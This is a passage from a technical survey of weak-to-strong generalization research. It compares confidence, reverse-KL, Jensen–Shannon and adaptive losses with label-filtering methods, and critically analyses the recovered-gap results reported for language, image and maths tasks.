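EleutherAI itself suggests that the effect may appear only in larger models. It estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, its student used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and only 256 times as much as its supervisor. OpenAI's curves show little effect in that region, so EleutherAI's result does not count against the large gain that OpenAI found with GPT-4.

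### Results from later papers

Other groups' results suggest that the loss can help students of about this size, at least on some tasks. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used it to train Qwen-7B on SciQ, a set of school science questions. They tried five supervisors of roughly one billion parameters and repeated each run three times. PGR rose for all five, and the largest increase was from 0.54 to 0.71.

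They also tested slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken request. With Llama-2-7B as the student, PGR fell for four of the five supervisors. The results were very noisy because the supervisors were already close to the ceiling. For the one supervisor whose PGR rose, the standard deviation across the three naive runs was 0.72. The test therefore shows no clear effect.

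In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) compared naive fine-tuning, the confidence loss and the product loss, using Qwen-14B as the student. The supervisor models were GPT-2 and the much stronger Qwen-1.8B. They used SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense understanding of short texts).

| Experiment | Naive PGR | Confidence loss | Product loss |
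|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, SciQ, mean of five supervisors | 0.52 | 0.63 | – |
| Cui and colleagues, slot filling, mean of five supervisors | 0.19 | 0.16 | – |
| Lang and colleagues, SciQ, GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Lang and colleagues, SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Lang and colleagues, BoolQ, GPT-2 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Lang and colleagues, BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
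| Lang and colleagues, CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Lang and colleagues, CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The gains on SciQ are consistent across both papers and all seven supervisors. They are evidence that naive training does not elicit everything a student of this size knows, at least about school science. But none of these students came close to OpenAI's figure of nearly 80%, and across Lang and colleagues' six comparisons the average PGR rose only from 0.26 to 0.32.

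The product loss did better here than in OpenAI's early tests. It nearly matched the confidence loss in most comparisons and clearly beat it on CosmosQA with the stronger supervisor. Which loss does better evidently depends on the models and the task.

Better labels can make the confidence term more useful. Cui and colleagues combined all five supervisors on SciQ using a Bayesian method that estimates the range of opinions behind their labels. With this method, the confidence term raised PGR from 0.63 to 0.83. When they simply averaged the losses for the five supervisors, it raised PGR from 0.64 to 0.75.

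*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, does not list the confidence loss among its four manually tuned baselines, so its best baseline PGR of 0.23 does not show how well the confidence loss would have done on the same task.

### When the student is confidently wrong

The confidence loss is the same whether the student or the supervisor is right. In the earlier example, the weak label is 0.3 and the student is at 0.8. If the correct answer is "no", naive fine-tuning would pull the student to the right side of 0.5. The confidence loss at α = 0.5 leaves the student on the wrong side, and at α = 0.75 it slightly raises the student's confidence in the wrong answer.

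Whether the loss helps overall depends on which model is usually right when the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate than the supervisor. In the earlier example of a supervisor at 70% and a student at 76%, the student was right in 11 of their 16 disagreements, so it should keep its answers. If the student scores only 66% and they disagree equally often, it is right in 6 and the supervisor in 10. Locking in the student's answers would keep its accuracy at 66%, while copying the supervisor would raise it to 70%.

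This plausibly explains the slight harm to small students, which can do little that their supervisors can't. It also fits the BoolQ results. Under naive fine-tuning with GPT-2's labels, Qwen-14B scored 65.9%, barely above its supervisor's 64.9%. The confidence loss lowered the student's score to 62.2%. With labels from Qwen-1.8B, which scored 78.9%, the same student reached 80.9% under naive fine-tuning and 82.5% with the confidence loss. The better labels probably helped the student learn the task better before its own answers became hard to change.

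BoolQ also shows that a capable model is not enough. Qwen-14B scored 89.9% when trained on correct labels, so it could do the task, but training on GPT-2's labels did not bring out that ability. The confidence loss reinforces the answers the student gives during training, which can be much worse than those it is capable of giving. Since the loss acts on early answers, the timing of the increase in α may matter a great deal. Lang and colleagues describe α as fixed, usually at 0.5, which would give a student's first guesses as much weight as its later answers.

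Confidence is also a poor sign of which case applies, because the loss produces it directly. At α = 0.75, every mixed label is either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, whatever the weak label. A student that fitted these labels would always be at least 75% confident, even on questions that neither model could answer. When both models make the same mistake, the loss reinforces it. If the weak label is 0.7 and the correct answer is "no", naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.7, while the confidence loss at α = 0.5 pulls it towards 0.85.

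A related problem arises when the labels are meant to teach the student something it doesn't already do. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a test in which a weaker model taught GPT-4o-mini a style of answering. The experimenters could not change the loss because they had no access to the model's weights, so they instead trained GPT-4o-mini on two answers to each question, one from the weak supervisor and one of its own. Its answers were more accurate than after training on the supervisor's answers alone, but it picked up less of the style. Training on its own answers preserved both its knowledge and the old style that the training was supposed to replace.

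## Replacing the loss

The confidence loss applies ordinary cross-entropy to a modified label, while other methods keep the weak label and change how the loss measures the student's distance from it. Most of them reduce the influence of labels that the supervisor is unsure about or that contradict a confident student.

### Forward and reverse losses

As before, let w be the weak label and f the student's probability of "yes". Four losses are in common use:

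- forward cross-entropy: −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)
- reverse cross-entropy: −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w)
- forward KL: w log(w / f) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − f))
- reverse KL: f log(f / w) + (1 − f) log((1 − f) / (1 − w))

Forward KL and forward cross-entropy differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so they train it identically. Reverse KL is reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction. Training changes that entropy, so the two reverse losses behave differently.

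Suppose the weak label is 0.55 and the student is at 0.9. The gradient of forward cross-entropy on the student's logit is f − w = 0.35, so the student becomes less confident until it reaches 0.55. It ends up as unsure as its supervisor, even though both favoured "yes" from the start. The gradient of reverse cross-entropy is

−f(1 − f) × log(w / (1 − w)) = −0.09 × 0.20 = −0.018

This pushes the student slightly towards 1. Under reverse cross-entropy, any label above 0.5 pushes the student towards a definite "yes" and any label below 0.5 towards a definite "no". A label of exactly 0.5 has no effect, because log(0.5 / 0.5) is zero.

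The table gives the gradients for a student at 0.9. Positive numbers lower its prediction.

| Loss | Label 0.55 | Label 0.5 | Label 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cross-entropy or forward KL | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reverse KL | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.018 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the supervisor confidently disagrees, as with the label of 0.1, reverse cross-entropy pulls the student in the same direction as forward cross-entropy, but only a quarter as hard. It can delay the student from changing its answer, whereas the confidence loss can prevent the change.

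On a single question, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student matches the weak label. Their minima differ when the student cannot match every label. Suppose it cannot tell three questions apart, and their weak labels are 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2. Forward KL is lowest at the average label, 0.46, so the student answers "no". Reverse KL averages the log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)), which gives 0.65 and the answer "yes". Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student to 1. Forward losses are called mass-covering because they make the student spread its probability over every answer to which the supervisor assigns probability, while reverse losses are called mode-seeking because they let the student concentrate on the answer with the most confident support.

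Settling helps if the supervisor's confident labels are its most reliable ones. If the label of 0.99 is a mistake, it outweighs two correct labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise for this reason. Reverse losses also need soft labels, because a hard label of 0 or 1 makes the logarithm infinite.

### What the theory guarantees

Yao, Yang and colleagues, like Mulgund and Pabbaraju, prove that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the misfit if its features are fixed and its possible rules form a convex set that includes the true rule. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.05, for example, the student's error is at most 0.25. The ceiling's error is zero under these assumptions, so the theorem guarantees a PGR, measured in loss, of only 0.17.

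A second theorem covers limited data and students that cannot express the truth, but its bound has extra error terms. The terms due to limited data shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Two others depend on the ceiling's error ε, and the proof bounds each by √(2ε) / γ, where γ is the smallest probability that any of the models assigns to a class. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, each of these two terms can reach 1.4. A model that always answers 50–50 has an error of at most 0.69, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these values.

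The proof does not carry over to forward KL, because one term in it could be positive or negative. Even so, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports simulations in which the student's gain was close to the misfit under both losses. In these simulations, a 16-layer network defined the truth and a two-layer network was the supervisor.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, study a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. They prove that the misfit limits the student's possible gain under every loss they consider, as it does under cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy is not in this family, but a student that minimised it on every question would give all of its supervisor's answers with full confidence, so its accuracy would equal the supervisor's and PGR would be 0.

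### Tests on preference data

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested the reverse losses on two datasets of paired replies, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters. Each family provided six supervisor-student pairs, or 12 settings across the two datasets. Every student trained for one epoch on 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the results are averages of three runs.

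| Result | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL beat forward KL | 12 of 12 | – |
| Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat forward cross-entropy | 10 of 12 | – |
| Reverse losses beat forward losses overall | – | 7 of 12 |
| Student trained with a reverse loss at or above its supervisor | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The GPT-2 results are too consistent to be chance, although the settings share models and data. The Pythia result is close to chance. Yao, Yang and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors are better and produce less noise, so the reverse losses have less to correct. If so, the benefit may shrink further with more capable supervisors. In two settings per family, the student did worse than its supervisor, presumably because real models don't meet the theorem's conditions.

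These counts are a poor measure of the gap, because a student that beats its supervisor by half a point adds as much to them as one that nearly reaches the ceiling.

They also combined reverse cross-entropy with the confidence term, using GPT-2 models and the harmlessness data. This was consistently more accurate than combining forward cross-entropy with the same term. The gradients suggest why the two work well together. In the earlier example, with the student at 0.8 and the weak label at 0.3, forward cross-entropy needs a confidence weight α above 0.71 to stop the student moving towards the label. Reverse cross-entropy needs only 0.40, because it pulls the student towards the label less strongly. The experiment used α = 0.2, which would slow the student in this example but not stop it.

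### Choosing the loss by the supervisor's confidence

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* offers a different argument for confident students, and one that doesn't require a convex set of prediction rules. Averaged over questions and training runs, it shows that:

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − reverse cross-entropy between the two + student's entropy + remainder

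Lower student entropy, meaning more confident predictions, makes the right-hand side smaller if the other terms stay the same. For example, with the supervisor at 0.55, the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy is 0.005 for a student at 0.6 and 0.29 for a student at 0.9. The more confident student has a much larger guaranteed gain, provided the remainder is small.

The remainder is large when the student is often confidently wrong. If the correct answer is "no", a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30, against 0.80 for the supervisor. The remainder equals the student's error multiplied by its distance from the average prediction of all the supervisors whose labels could have produced that student, so it is zero if the student matches this average. Usually nobody can calculate the average, so although the inequality explains why justified confidence helps,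 a developer cannot use it to check whether a particular student's confidence is justified.

The paper also tests a supervisor with low confidence in every label, by moving each weak label towards 0.5 without changing which answer it favours. In the most extreme version, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.5004. As the labels approached 0.5, accuracy dropped quickly under ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high under reverse cross-entropy. Reverse KL was much less robust than reverse cross-entropy, as expected from the gradients above, because it still draws the student towards the label's exact value. Under reverse cross-entropy, different batches of examples also pushed the model's weights in more consistent directions, and the weights moved further from their starting point.

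This test changes the supervisor's confidence but none of its answers. Reverse cross-entropy can recover an answer from a faint signal, but it cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

Since forward cross-entropy works well on confident labels, the paper proposes confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, which uses the reverse form for the 5% to 30% of labels nearest 0.5 and the forward form for the rest. The paper compares it with symmetric cross-entropy, an older loss that adds the two forms with fixed weights. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to forward cross-entropy, in percentage points, over six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models on each preference dataset.

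| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.30 | +0.68 |
| Confidence loss | −0.08 | +0.60 |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | +0.32 | +1.02 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | +0.08 | +1.29 |

Reverse cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy in five of the six harmlessness comparisons, including all three with Qwen models. Supervisors on that task are probably confident most of the time, so the reverse loss has little uncertainty to ignore. Adding the forward loss recovered most of the lost accuracy. The largest gain was on helpfulness, where Qwen-14B with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor rose from 66.0% to 69.2%.

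The comparison is biased towards the new losses because their figures are the best of several settings (four for the confidence-adaptive loss, five for symmetric cross-entropy), while the plain losses had no comparable setting to choose. With 4,000 test questions and accuracy near 68%, the standard error of one score is about 0.7 points, so picking the best of several results could produce part of the average gain. The paper gives no ceilings for these tasks, so the gains cannot be converted to PGR.

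PGR can be estimated for image classification because the paper reuses Burns and colleagues' combination of AlexNet as supervisor and DINO models as students. Based on their figures for the supervisor and the ceilings, the larger student's PGR rises from 0.55 with forward cross-entropy to 0.73 with the confidence-adaptive loss, while the smaller student's is 0.72 with either loss. These values are approximate because the two papers' training runs differ somewhat.

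With reverse cross-entropy alone, both students scored below AlexNet's 56.6% on the same images. The larger student scored 54.6% and the smaller one 44.7%. One likely cause is the number of classes. The reverse gradient on a class's logit is proportional to the student's current probability for that class, and a student that starts undecided among 1,000 classes gives each about 0.001, so even a clear weak label has little effect at first. Results from yes-or-no questions may therefore not carry over to tasks with many possible answers.

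### An adaptive loss for images

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, wanted the weight on the student's own answer to change with its confidence. Their loss has the same two terms as the confidence loss, but replaces the fixed weight α with a weight β calculated for each image. Their formula simplifies to:

β = p(supervisor's class) / (p(supervisor's class) + p(student's class))

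Both probabilities are the student's. If the two models choose the same class, β is 0.5. If they disagree, β is smaller, and it shrinks as the student becomes more confident. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor answers "no", β = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. The published formula therefore gives the student's answer the least weight when the student disagrees most confidently, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. With a weak label of 0.3, the mixed label is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, low enough to change the student's answer to "no". The confidence loss at α = 0.5 gives 0.65, which keeps the answer at "yes".

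The loss still did slightly better than the confidence loss in Guo and colleagues' tests. Most of their experiments also train the strong model on correct labels, so only the ones without those labels measure weak-to-strong generalisation.

| Student trained on the supervisor's predictions only | Standard distillation | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, mean PGR of five pairs | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
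| ImageNet, pre-trained student | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| iNaturalist species photographs, pre-trained student | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

On ImageNet, the adaptive loss and standard distillation, which here means matching the supervisor's soft labels, differ by only 0.19 percentage points of accuracy, out of a gap of 3.2 points. In distillation, the supervisor usually labels the same images it trained on. If that happened here, its labels were more accurate than its test score suggests, and every PGR in the table is too high. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the recovered gap.

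### Losses designed for noisy labels

Machine-learning researchers had developed losses for mislabelled data long before weak-to-strong generalisation became a topic. One of them uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the student and the label with their average, m, instead of directly with each other:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(label, m) + ½ KL(student, m)

*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded, unlike cross-entropy. If the weak label is 0.01 and the student predicts 0.99, the cross-entropy is 4.56 and rises without limit as the student becomes more confident. The Jensen–Shannon loss is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69, so a single wrong label cannot dominate training. The 2021 loss also allows the two distributions to have unequal weights instead of one half each.

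Yao, Xu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with six divergences, using GPT-2 models and the same two preference datasets. On the original weak labels, the Jensen–Shannon loss was slightly worse than cross-entropy, while reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) were more likely to beat cross-entropy. They then inverted a random 10% to 40% of the weak labels, so that 0.8 became 0.2. On these labels, the best loss was the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and is also bounded. It sometimes beat the next best loss by as much as 3%.

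With half of the labels inverted, the Jensen–Shannon loss did better than cross-entropy in most settings. This result is not useful evidence about robustness, because a label that is as likely to be inverted as not contains no information about the supervisor's answer. On the harmlessness data, average accuracy was 35.4% with Jensen–Shannon and 33.2% with cross-entropy, both far worse than guessing.

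The milder tests are meaningful, but they measure resistance to random errors, which students already filter out well when they have enough data. A supervisor's systematic errors are harder to filter out. When a student has learned to predict such an error, its prediction matches the wrong label, so a loss that discounts surprising labels still gives that label full weight.

Burns and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tried generalised cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, on the errors of real weak supervisors and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. The loss multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, where p is the student's probability for the labelled answer and q is a number between 0 and 1. If q = 0.7 and p = 0.1, the gradient is about a fifth of its usual size. They also added random noise to the weak labels to discourage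 copying, as described earlier, and this did not help either. They did not tune these methods fully, so better settings might still help.

The confidence term also seems to make the choice of loss less important. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove that training with one divergence plus the confidence term is equivalent to training with another divergence plus a transformed confidence term. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that transformation, so the choice of loss can still affect results. In their experiments with the confidence term, reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence gave slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy in most settings, while the advantage of the Hellinger distance shrank.

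### How much of the gap remains

Lang and colleagues included three of these losses in their comparison on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, with Qwen-14B as the student. All the methods used the same supervisors and ceilings, so their PGRs are directly comparable.

| Task and supervisor | Naive | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
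| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Reverse KL did better than naive fine-tuning in all six comparisons, which supports the GPT-2 results with a much larger student. The Jensen–Shannon loss had almost the same average but clearly helped in only four. Both averages are close to the confidence loss's 0.32, and differences that small could easily be noise.

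The adaptive loss did worse than naive fine-tuning on average and in four of the six comparisons. This may be because its weighting favours the supervisor whenever the student confidently disagrees. That should do the most harm when the supervisor is weak, and the loss did lower PGR on all three tasks when GPT-2 was the supervisor.

On average, reverse KL removed about a tenth of the shortfall that naive fine-tuning left. On SciQ with GPT-2's labels, it produced a student 13.8 points more accurate than its supervisor but still 14.9 points below the ceiling. On BoolQ with the same supervisor, the student scored 66.3%, against 64.9% for the supervisor and 89.9% for the ceiling. The student beat its supervisor, as the theorem for reverse KL would predict, but 94% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling remained.

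## Filtering, weighting and correcting the weak labels

An experimenter can change the student's training labels instead of the loss, by dropping, down-weighting or replacing some of them. Each approach requires some evidence of which labels are wrong. If that evidence comes only from the supervisor's outputs, the method adds no information beyond what the student already receives. Some methods instead add information from the student's prior knowledge, additional models or correct labels for another task.

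### The supervisor's own confidence

Burns and colleagues tried the simplest filter, confidence thresholding. They ranked the examples in each class by the weak supervisor's confidence, kept the top 5% to 20% and trained the student on those. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles.

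The weak supervisors in these experiments were usually well calibrated, meaning that labels given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. The filter therefore selected more accurate labels, but it discarded at least 80% of the data, probably including many of the harder questions. A calibrated soft label already reflects the supervisor's uncertainty, so the filter adds no information about which answers are right.

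A gentler method keeps every label but gives uncertain ones less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, apply this to pairs of replies. The weak model scores both replies, and the difference g between the scores sets the pair's weight in the student's loss:

weight = 2 × (σ(g) − 0.5), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76. The student's score is how often a separate reward model rates its replies above those it wrote before preference training. Weighting averaged 72.3% over six comparisons, against 68.5% for keeping the most confident 30% of pairs and 67.5% for keeping 40%. The best cut-off also varied between datasets.

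Afzali and colleagues report a larger advantage over an earlier method that uses unweighted weak labels, but that method also trains its supervisors differently. Its supervisors agreed with human preferences on only 52% to 57% of pairs, compared with 63% to 69% for those in the new method. A better-controlled test kept the same supervisor but changed the weight to σ(g), which lies between 0.5 and 1 and so separates confident labels from uncertain ones much less. With Qwen models, the average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that weighting itself helps.

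Students trained on the weighted labels also scored higher on average than students trained on human labels for the same pairs. The human labels evidently don't set an upper limit on student scores in this experiment, so PGR would not be a meaningful measure.

### Checking labels against the student's features

EleutherAI looked for wrong labels by fitting probes to the weak labels, using features from the middle layer of the pre-trained student. One probe predicted each example's label from the labels of its 50 nearest neighbours, and another used logistic regression. EleutherAI then dropped the examples whose weak labels differed most from a probe's predictions, usually 10% of the data, and trained the student on the rest. In a separate test, it kept all the examples but replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions.

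Both approaches did worse than plain training overall, with poor results on many datasets and occasional gains on others. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a filter of this size that dropped only wrong labels would raise label accuracy only from 70% to 78%.

A real probe is far from perfect because it is trained on the weak labels and can learn the supervisor's systematic errors. It therefore mainly detects labels that break a pattern. These are the errors most like random noise, which students already filter out well. EleutherAI's default training also included the confidence term, which may have left less for the probes to correct.

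EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. That result doesn't rule out other kinds of relabelling, and AI agents at Anthropic later found label-correction methods that worked on one small pair of models.

### Learning to recognise a wrong label

Correct labels for one dataset can help find wrong labels in another. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to do this.

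1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
2. The network learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's internal features at the end of its answer.
3. The supervisor labels the questions in the target dataset, and the network estimates how likely each label is to be correct.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest estimates.

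For general-knowledge questions, the network learned from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then selected labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. The table averages the accuracy of eight students, two of them the same size as their supervisor. Each method selected the same number of examples.

| How the training examples were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 71.8% |
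| Supervisor's confidence | 71.9% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 72.0% |
| Score from an outside reward model | 71.2% |
| Supervisor's confidence, with five demonstrations in its prompt | 73.4% |
| Trust function | 74.2% |
| At random, with correct labels | 74.3% |

Students trained on randomly selected weak labels scored 2.5 points lower than those trained on correct labels. Selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence, or by agreement with a second supervisor, recovered less than a tenth of that loss. Using the outside reward model lowered the average score, so adding another model is not enough if it is unsuited to the task. Five demonstrations recovered more than half of the loss, and the trust function recovered almost all of it.

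In this comparison, a filter nearly closed the gap between weak and correct labels without changing the student or its loss. But the filter needed correct labels from another dataset. It worked best when the two datasets had the same format and became less reliable when the task changed from multiple-choice questions to chess.

For the main chess experiment, the network learned from correctly labelled puzzles in the same collection. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline for recovery, but their results can be converted to PGR. The trust function raised PGR from 0.38 to 0.50 for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student and from 0.95 to 1.13 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student.

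The Qwen3 student exceeded its ceiling mainly because it trained on better-chosen puzzles. It solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, against a ceiling of 39.9% from training on correct labels for random puzzles. Training on correct labels for the selected puzzles gave 43.6%, and PGR measured against that ceiling is 1.01. The filter selected more of the easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain, because a random selection with the same mix of difficulty gave 35.9%, less than the 38.1% from an ordinary random selection.

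A small number of correct labels from the target task can also help to choose the cut-off. If n labels pass the filter and the experimenters can check them all, an upper limit on the error rate is:

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For any one cut-off chosen in advance, the probability that the true error rate exceeds this limit is at most δ. If 5% of 1,000 checked labels are wrong and δ = 0.05, the limit is 8.9%. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues aimed for at most 10% wrong labels, this rule kept 16.1% of the pool and met the target.

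### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

A correct label can teach the student nothing new. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which the teacher and the student can both use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The student can learn a hard pattern from examples that contain both kinds, as in the image model of Oh and colleagues.

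Examples with only a hard pattern usually have unreliable labels, and those with only an easy pattern contain nothing harder to learn. How well the student learns the hard pattern therefore depends on how many examples have both patterns, not on the size of the dataset. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density.

They estimate it without correct labels, in two steps.

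1. They treat the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as containing only a hard pattern.
2. They compare each remaining example with these, by taking the largest absolute inner product between their feature vectors. A high value suggests that the example also contains a hard pattern.

Suppose the first feature measures the easy pattern and the second measures the hard one. An example with only the hard pattern might be (0, 3). Its inner product with (2, 3), an example containing both patterns, is 9, while its inner product with (2, 0), an easy-only example, is 0. A confidence threshold would keep both (2, 3) and (2, 0), because the supervisor is confident about each. In both steps, the algorithm sets the cut-off where the distribution of scores changes most clearly.

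Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 language datasets with the same two models as EleutherAI, training only linear classifiers on the models' features. They varied the share of detected overlap examples in the student's data from 0% to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose with that share, by an amount that depended on the dataset. Some students came close to the ceiling, while others stayed near their supervisor's accuracy. Where the data contained too few overlap examples, or the detection was too noisy, some did worse than their supervisor. The same three outcomes appeared on nine further datasets, whose weak labels combined several imperfect sources.

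The method can also help to decide where to collect more unlabelled data. At each round, the algorithm draws a batch from the source with the highest value of:

estimated overlap density + √(2 ln T / n)

Here T is the number of rounds and n is how often the algorithm has used that source. The second term makes the algorithm try little-used sources before settling on one. Shin and colleagues created two sources from each dataset, with estimated overlap densities of 90% and 10%, and ran 25 rounds. With accurate density estimates, the rule would draw about 85% of its batches from the higher-density source. Students trained on the batches it selected did better on Amazon reviews and DREAM, a dialogue comprehension test, than students trained on randomly chosen sources. Shin and colleagues do not expect this improvement on every dataset.

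This approach adds information through new examples, even though the same supervisor labels them. It suggests that a gap that persists with one set of questions may shrink with another. It cannot help if the available data contain almost no examples with both patterns.

### Bringing back the hard questions

Filters tend to remove hard questions, which the student may need to use its full ability. Shi and colleagues address this with two stages of training on mathematics problems from GSM8K, which is school-level, and the harder MATH dataset.

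1. The supervisor writes ten solutions to each problem. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten is the confidence. The student trains only on problems above a confidence threshold.
2. The trained student writes several solutions to each discarded problem, and a similar filter keeps its most consistent answers. A fresh copy of the student then trains on the problems from both stages.

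The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the ceiling, calculated from the reported accuracies and PGRs. The gap for Llama 3 on MATH is missing because its reported figures are inconsistent.

| Models and task | Naive PGR | After stage one | After stage two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 5.6 points |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 | – |
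| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 27.3 points |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 8.2 points |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, even though confidence thresholding had done little for Burns and colleagues. One likely reason is that agreement among ten solutions is stronger evidence of correctness when a problem has many possible answers, because two wrong answers usually differ, which they can't on a yes-or-no question. Drawing ten solutions also gets more information from the supervisor than drawing one.

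Shi and colleagues found that stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but eventually made the student worse. As the filtering threshold rose to 100%, the average difficulty of the remaining problems, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

The second stage brings back some of the difficult problems and adds the student's own knowledge. It produced only about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319 for Llama 3 on GSM8K, 24 for DeepSeek on GSM8K, and 3 out of 500 for DeepSeek on MATH. These are the best results from several thresholds, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

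The PGRs above 1 need similar caution. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the standard error of one accuracy score is about 1.1 points, or 0.2 in PGR. The ceiling may also be low, because a modern chatbot's worked solutions can be better training text than a dataset's reference solutions. DeepSeek's rise in PGR from 0.51 to 0.90 on GSM8K, which leaves a tenth of the gap unclosed, is the most reliable result because the gap is wide enough for test noise to matter little.

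### Deciding when the student knows the answer

Lang and colleagues let the student replace weak labels only on questions it is likely to answer correctly. They first asked the student questions from ARC, a set of school science exams, and checked its answers against the correct ones. They then trained a classifier built on the student to predict which questions the student would get right. On the target task, the student's answer replaces the weak label if the classifier's score is above 0.8.

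The other questions keep an adjusted weak label, equal to 0.9 times the original plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels on similar questions. This adjustment can change an answer only if the original weak label was between about 0.44 and 0.56. The student trains on the resulting labels while the classifier continues to train on ARC.

The comparison covers the same tasks, models and losses as the previous section. Each row of the table gives the best result from the five alternative losses.

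| Task and supervisor | Naive PGR | Best alternative loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 (confidence) | 0.65 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.60 (adaptive) | 0.71 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.06 (reverse KL) | 0.15 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.40 (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.31 (reverse KL) | 0.35 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.36 (product) | 0.45 |
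| Mean | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Selective labelling did best in all six rows, even though it was compared with the best loss for each row, which favours the losses. On average, more than half of the gap remained.

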